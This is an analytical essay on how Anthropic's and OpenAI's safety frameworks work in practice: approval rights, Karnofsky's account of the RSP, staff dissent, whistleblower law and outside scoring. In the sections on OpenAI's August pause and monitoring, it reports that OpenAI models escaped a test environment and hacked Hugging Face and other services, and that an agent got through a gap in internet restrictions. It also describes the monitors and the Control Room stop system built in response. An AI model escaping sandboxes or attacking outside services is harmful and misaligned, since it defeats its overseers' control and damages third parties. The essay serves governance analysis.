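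The Risk Report goes through a longer process. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, and separate internal reviewers look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer then make their decision and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and the internal feedback. The directors therefore see the reviewers' objections, but normally only after management has decided.

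Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every model, so it can ordinarily launch a model without waiting for one. But a report can constrain teams long after it comes out. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with the safeguards the report describes, or else track and report noteworthy departures. An engineer who wants to loosen a filter described in the report would therefore be changing a practice the company has made public.

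Anthropic shares the final, unredacted report with staff who have regular clearance, and they can object if the public version leaves out something important. OpenAI gives its staff a summary only if they ask.

Anthropic's staff can also report suspected violations anonymously. The recipients include at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, substantiated or not. OpenAI takes complaints about its framework through a general policy for raising concerns and promises to investigate them.

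### Who can stop what

| Decision | Anthropic (RSP version 3.0) | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework version 2 and later procedures) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions. The chief executive and the officer decide together on plans that follow from a Risk Report. | The chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision. |
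| Going ahead mainly because rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. | The usual procedure applies, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards. |
| Continuing a training run or experiment | The officer approves relevant development decisions. | Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected on-call teams to pause activity that sets off its most serious alerts, unless they can quickly rule out danger. |
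| Changing the framework | The board approves changes that the chief executive and the officer propose, after consulting the Trust. | The leadership decides after hearing the group. The board can reverse the decision. |

The last row matters for an engineer who, before obeying an order to launch, asks whether the board has amended the policy. That is the right question at Anthropic, but OpenAI's chief executive can approve an amendment as well as a launch, so an engineer there can only ask whether the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed the change and whether the directors have objected.

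OpenAI's directors have been able to object from the beginning. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) described a board veto over model development and release. OpenAI later turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that can delay releases, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. A veto only helps if the directors hear about a decision in time and are willing to confront management. Requiring approval is stronger, because a decision can't go ahead until the directors agree to it. Anthropic requires board approval for amendments and for arguments about rivals, but not for ordinary launches.

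Ordinary launches at Anthropic depend heavily on how well the chief executive and the officer get along. Version 3.0 has no rule for what happens if they disagree about a Risk Report.

### What one insider saw

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky published a detailed account of how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) worked in practice, which an organisation chart can't show. He was speaking for himself, not the company. He had collaborated with METR in 2023 on the idea behind these policies, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and led the rewrite that produced version 3.0.

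His best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Anthropic wanted to stop people from using Claude to make biological and chemical weapons. Its researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, largely because the RSP created pressure to do so.

After the filters were invented, engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other people had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and work with partner companies that offer Claude to run the same filters on their platforms. These people had different managers, priorities, and opinions about what was dangerous.

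Karnofsky thinks that without the Responsible Scaling Policy, only some staff would have cared about jailbreaks, and the defences would have been weak because so many parts had to work at once. The policy gave everyone a public goal that the leadership supported, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thinks most of the policy's force came from everyone knowing that this goal was shared, since anyone who endangered it would face resistance and perhaps a complaint to senior people.

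Karnofsky also says that Anthropic's written report on these safeguards affected later decisions. When someone proposed changing how the filters worked or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This is close to what Hart would look for, because people were citing a published standard to each other in their ordinary work. But we can't tell from this whether they would have kept to the standard if the leadership had wanted otherwise. Karnofsky lists public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews among the incentives, and those would also influence an employee who never thought of the RSP as a rule.

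The policy's effects on security were more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security work faster, which Karnofsky considers good. It also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

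Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed it had to stop sophisticated technical employees from stealing weights they had permission to use. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, in which case Anthropic probably met it without the new limits on data. Barnard's first condition for accepting an order was that the recipient understands it. Because staff understood the standard differently, people who were all trying to comply could be working towards quite different things.

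### Ambitious but achievable goals

Anthropic faced a bigger problem with the levels above ASL-3, which people generally understood to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

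He says the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Teams could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon.

The unreachable target also put pressure on risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would call for a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result, but a policy like this gives a company a reason to avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed.

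From these cases he concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where you'll run faster if you try to beat your own record than if you try to beat the world record. Strong resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be both ambitious and achievable. ASL-3 security was either achievable but unambitious or ambitious but out of reach, depending on who interpreted it, and the higher levels were nowhere near achievable. Anthropic had set its goals by asking what would make the risk low rather than what its teams could deliver.

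Version 3.0 puts this idea into practice with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic shares with all full-time employees and publishes with redactions. The goals aren't hard commitments, but the company promises to grade its progress openly and to avoid lowering goals merely because it missed them. One goal is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its public reward programme combined.

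Karnofsky's claim that an achievable goal gets a team to do the work is plausible, but it is less helpful for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train. A limit is supposed to apply even when the work isn't finished, and what a team can achieve in a year may fall far short of what would make the model safe. Karnofsky's reply is that he doesn't believe any leading AI company would hold itself back significantly because of such a limit, which is also why he wants to drop unilateral commitments.

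His testimony needs some care because he was defending a rewrite he had led, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. There is also no comparison group, such as a similar company that faced the same threats without an RSP. Anthropic might have built good filters anyway because its researchers were worried about biological weapons. Some of what he says is awkward for the company, especially about the pressure on risk assessment. That makes it more believable, but the awkward parts also support his case for the rewrite.

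The threat of a pause may not explain all of the pressure. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice after the rewrite had removed the general commitment to pause. There may have been good technical reasons for the revisions, but evidently a threshold can be hard to keep fixed even when less depends on it.

### OpenAI's August pause

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

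OpenAI restricted its research before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed workloads one by one to see which could safely resume. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

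OpenAI found on the night of August 6 that Astra might be Critical, and announced the restrictions on Astra work the next day. On August 18, it disclosed a broader measure, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

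OpenAI has explained the slowdown in different ways. Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow work on Astra. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* also described them as part of a general tightening. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company had paused certain training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems.

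The timing and scope of each measure help show whether the incident or the framework prompted it. The immediate stop on code-running jobs came before the finding about Astra, so the incident must have caused it. Within a day of the finding, OpenAI restricted Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which suggests that the framework prompted these measures. The two-week training pause was probably mostly due to the incident, because it also covered other models and the framework has no rule that would halt models below the Critical level.

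The incident and the framework both mattered. The incident exposed weaknesses that OpenAI had to fix regardless of what it thought of Astra. Under the framework, OpenAI singled out one model for the strictest treatment and could use a public category to explain the delay. It is unclear whether "cannot rule out" would have had the same effect without the incident.

OpenAI acted on a suspicion, which does count in the framework's favour. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI got its answer much sooner. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so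 it built a new test from 20 recent serious flaws. It also had experts assess the model against well-protected software. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

On the same day, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the framework's halt rule never stopped development entirely. OpenAI had continued some work on Astra under tighter controls while the finding was provisional, and it considered the necessary protections to be in place by the time the finding was firm. It had expected to make the update before any model became Critical, but in mid-August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, it still only intended to make it.

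### What the framework had missed

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The gap was in how OpenAI handled models before release.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework focuses mainly on deployment. For a model with High hacking ability, even safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour need only be ready before large-scale internal use. The framework covers a model still in development only if forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk at that stage. But a model can do damage while the company is still testing how dangerous it is.

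The tests add to the problem because they involve running the model with one of its main restraints removed. The framework requires testers to use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, which is a sensible way to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

OpenAI had partly anticipated the danger, warning in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxing (keeping a program in a closed-off environment) or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. It also required isolation and network controls for High models, but as part of security practices aimed mainly at human adversaries inside and outside the company. Monitoring had a more obvious gap, since OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor all the training and other runs in which models used tools.

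OpenAI's new monitoring system changed who can stop an experiment. Automated detectors monitor a model as it works and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. The older procedure for releases required the Safety Advisory Group to persuade the leadership that a model was too dangerous.

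OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Barnard's account predicts resistance to restrictions this burdensome, but OpenAI's announcements contain little information about how willingly its researchers accepted them.

### Reviews at every stage

By November 2026, OpenAI had divided a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Researchers rely more on isolation and monitoring early on, when they know less about how the model behaves. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so it is unclear how many it does review.

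OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system through which safety cases directly affect researchers. Every research job in which a model works as an agent must link to an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job stops.

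Control Room comes closest of any arrangement at either company to turning a written rule into a physical constraint. A researcher can't run the job without an approved safety case, so it hardly matters whether that researcher respects the rule. The rule's authority still matters for the people who approve safety cases and for anyone able to change the software. If approvers treat approval as a formality, Control Room will allow jobs whose safety cases haven't been properly reviewed.

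In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. New abilities keep appearing as models improve, so evidence about one model may not carry over to the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full. By then, OpenAI had had to pause training again because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions.

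## What happens when staff think the framework is being ignored?

If a manager approves a weak safety case to meet a deadline, the researchers working on the model might well notice. But they have no formal power over the executives they would need to correct, so they can enforce the framework only by objecting or quitting.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the standard account of these options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain to people who could put things right (voice). Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that keeps people from leaving straight away and gives them a reason to complain first.

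Exit works only if departures hurt the organisation and its managers understand why people left. Hirschman developed his theory after wondering why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the competition had made them worse. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so managers lost their most demanding critics, and because the state covered the railways' losses, they had little financial reason to improve. An AI company with plenty of investors could get worse in the same way if its most cautious researchers resigned. Hirschman also noted that firms with the same faults can simply exchange unhappy customers. Similarly, a researcher who leaves one AI company in disgust and joins a similar one doesn't put much pressure on either.

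Voice, or objecting from within, requires a listener with the power to act and a speaker who can bear the consequences. It carries more weight if the speaker might leave, so too much loyalty can weaken it. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to see them as the resident dissenters, whose objections they could predict and discount.

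Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, someone who quits an AI company also still has to live with what its products do. Hirschman thought that people in this position might stay for fear that things would get worse without them, or resign in protest and keep fighting from outside.

Such protests are ambiguous evidence of a framework's authority. An employee who tells an executive "the framework requires this test and you skipped it" is treating the framework as a rule that binds executives, much as Hart would expect. If the employee then has to tell a newspaper, the executive evidently did not treat the framework as binding. An employee who says only "this is dangerous" may be right, but isn't relying on the framework. The public record also overrepresents failed objections, because those that succeed inside the company rarely become news.

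### The price of speaking in 2024

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and the loss of their vested equity, which was often most of what they had earned there. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. The terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and told the journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported the story in Vox. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known. OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

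The terms had kept departing staff nearly silent. Managers could see that safety researchers were leaving, but outsiders could not hear why, and colleagues who stayed had reason to think they would one day have to sign the same terms.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal conduct, were of little use to them because much of what worried them was not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who publicly share confidential information about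 risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

A hotline doesn't help much if staff expect to be punished for taking concerns higher up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo on the company's weak protection against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, he says he received an official warning for sharing it, and OpenAI later fired him. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, members of Congress noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices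 itself. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan requested details of the company's whistleblower protections to help decide whether federal intervention might be necessary.

Almost none of this dispute was about the text of the Preparedness Framework, which was only months old. Former employees did accuse OpenAI of violating its internal safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 in India, but those procedures were older than the framework.

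### What the law and the companies now protect

California's AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses part of the problem. Its whistleblower provisions apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. They don't cover contractors, and they probably don't cover researchers who only make models more capable.

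A protected employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model behaving in certain ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

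The employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law makes a large developer's safety commitments legally binding, as Fortune (2026) reported when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments. So an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating its framework doesn't also have to show that dozens of people might die. This gives safety staff a good reason to argue from the framework's text.

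The permitted recipients are the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, and a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

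Other employees have some protection under an older section of California's Labor Code, which covers anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior. Nobody outside the government knows yet how often staff have used SB 53, and the attorney general doesn't have to publish anonymised figures until 2027.

The companies' own policies overlap with the law. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It had found such terms in some of its earlier severance agreements.

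### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees told The New York Times that no new security measures followed (*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reprinted by DT Next). Others had raised similar concerns for months, and some had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed these questions or acted too slowly.

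OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". This does not contradict the employees' account. They had used an internal channel and reached people with the power to act, so the failure was in the company's response.

The Times described the emails as being about inadequate monitoring in general, not a breach of the Preparedness Framework. The two employees would have found little in the framework to cite, because it dealt mainly with deployment. It is much easier for an executive to put a launch date ahead of a colleague's worry than ahead of a rule the company has published. The episode is poor evidence that OpenAI's staff or executives disregarded the framework, but it suggests that safety concerns could be set aside to keep to the release schedule when no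 specific rule supported them.

Outsiders have been more willing to accuse OpenAI of breaking its rules. In November 2026, California sued the company over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

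### A petition that executives signed too

Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, and many had not decided whether it was. Some later reports wrongly described the statement as a call to slow down.

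An early version of the letter carried 1,171 names, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the day after it came out. In a post that thezvi quotes, Jasmine Wang, then a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading labs. Her guess implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, which is possible only if it excludes most employees of Google and Meta, since only some of their much larger workforces work on advanced AI. The number of signatures is therefore much more reliable than the percentage. Nearly 400 of the signers worked at OpenAI, according to a letter by former employees described in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, which would be more than a quarter of the total.

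Employees took very little risk by speaking up through the petition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic endorsed the petition on the day it came out. An employee who signs something the chief executive has signed is hardly enforcing a rule against management. Signers also had quite different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

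The petition still raises a problem for safety frameworks, though its signers did not accuse anyone of breaking one. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it collectively. If so, a company would struggle to keep any rule that required it to stop while others went on, even if its staff fully respected its framework. Signers who believed this had good reason to appeal to the government instead of their own safety committees.

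### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the phase in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had grasped it but felt they had to race because someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should settle in a company's internal chat. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on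 improving models' abilities. He also urged researchers who stayed to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported.

Losing one pretraining researcher can't have hurt Anthropic much, so by Hirschman's reasoning Coxon's departure should have had little effect. But Coxon was free to criticize the company publicly, unlike OpenAI's departing staff before 2024. About 100 million people had seen his posts within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than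 I disagree with him", and published a plan that involved continuing to build.

Hubinger's reply suggests that speaking up is fairly safe at Anthropic, at least for a senior researcher. Amodei's reply shows that a chief executive can agree with a complaint without much changing. Complaints often work by exposing something managers would rather deny, but Amodei mostly conceded the point. He and Altman did both call for a slowdown that September, but they were also responding to the Hugging Face attack and to pressure from many others, so it is hard to say how much Coxon influenced them.

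Coxon's published complaints were about the race as a whole, not a breach of the RSP. He could hardly have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise to stop, because the February rewrite had already removed its general commitment to pause. A company can fully comply with such a framework and still do what Coxon thought was reckless.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Wang and two other members of its safety staff, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established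 company procedures". People familiar with the matter told the Journal that this meant sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

A week later, the three researchers published a four-page letter. They addressed it to board members and several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they wrote that they had followed the company's working norms and coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives. They also denied telling The Information, a news site, about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

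Each of them also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and believed that this was the real reason, according to The Indian Express (2026).
- Balesni said that OpenAI had complained of too much talk with outside safety organisations, and took this to imply a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI monitorable, and the letter's signers said that this work included taking care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Scripps News reported.
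- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and the IT department never completed her request to remove it. The letter adds that she told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They did not describe that breach, and said they normally kept employment matters private. They also said that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct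 by the three, involving multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Both accounts could be partly true. Wang confirms that there was an incident involving an executive's email, although she describes it as innocent. OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. But it asked staff and the public to take its findings on trust, and the only detailed account came from the people it had dismissed. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. He also pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for open debate whether or not it meant it, so only steps that an insincere company would avoid could reassure the remaining staff.

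The effect on those staff depends less on why Korbak lost his job than on why they think he did. He had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be free to say so. A colleague who read that has to decide whether it was connected to his losing his job. If Tyler is right about fair procedure, leaving the reason unwritten and unexplained does damage even when the decision is correct. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would at least let people know when they were taking a risk.

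SB 53 would give them limited help. METR is not a permitted recipient under the law, so information Korbak shared with it would not count as a protected report. His internal warnings might count if he had reason to believe they revealed a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but he would then have to show that they contributed to his dismissal.

Of the protests in 2026, this letter came closest to holding OpenAI to its own rules. Its signers asked the company to honour its public commitment from September to embed outside safety auditors, and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. The auditor commitment was separate from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. Both sides therefore accepted the commitment as a standard for judging the company, which neither did with the framework's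 text.

### Robinson's case for culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the same time. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. In an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he argued that people worried about AI need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws.

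Robinson's main complaint was with what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this reflected a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. That approach might have been good enough for weaker models, but he now wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe, and he wanted companies to bring in such expertise. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems.

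OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when necessary, The Indian Express reported. It also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and to better real-time monitoring. It had paused training and shelved a finished model in the preceding weeks. But Robinson could answer that the pauses came after models had escaped their restraints, as would be expected of a company that solves problems as they arise.

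Colleagues who stayed had mixed reactions to Robinson's critique. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called its core "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as "a massive success", arguing that if companies have now learned that scaling models much further is too dangerous, they learned it through iterative deployment. That reasonably defends past use of the policy, but Robinson mostly objected to continuing it with more dangerous models.

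In the reported parts of his essay, Robinson doesn't accuse OpenAI of violating the framework whose drafting he had led, though he was better placed than almost anyone to spot a violation. He appealed instead to a general standard of care. This could be a sign that OpenAI follows its framework. It also means that he did not think following the framework would be enough.

Mowshowitz agreed that people determined to game rules will always find a way, but he wanted good rules and laws as well as a better culture. Outsiders can check for a missed test far more easily than for a careless attitude, and Robinson's argument tends to obscure this advantage of written rules. Written rules also help people with little power. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives about monitoring needed either a clear rule they could cite or managers who would have taken their warning seriously without one.

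## How can outsiders tell whether the promises are kept?

Even a missed test is hard for outsiders to spot if the company chooses which tests to describe. A bank that wants to build on a new model, for example, has to find out what the developer committed to in its framework, whether it kept those commitments, and whether it is right to conclude that the remaining risk is low. Anyone can read the framework, but the bank depends on what the developer is willing to show to answer the second question, and even more so to answer the third.

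### What the text commits a company to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, which had previously rated AI companies' risk management. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them by how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. They scored each company on every criterion, quoted the text behind each score and explained their reasoning.

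Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. These scores are very low, but the standard is demanding and partly SaferAI's own, since Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also led the writing of the template behind the criteria.

A company that copied the best-scoring company on each criterion would score 54 percent, so a company at the median could triple its score without developing any new practices. Governance had the most room for improvement this way, as copying could raise the median score there from 20 percent to 75. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI.

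Some of the gaps would matter directly to the bank. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for steps as drastic as pausing development, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has considered something.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. They allowed that some of the vagueness could be pragmatic. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its precise early deadline of three months for testing led to rushed tests. When a technology is unfamiliar, a company is more likely to get a precise promise wrong than a vague one, even though outsiders can check the precise one more easily.

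The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company's score can be higher or lower than its actual practices deserve. The scores also date from December 2025, so Anthropic's 34 percent is for a policy it replaced two months later.

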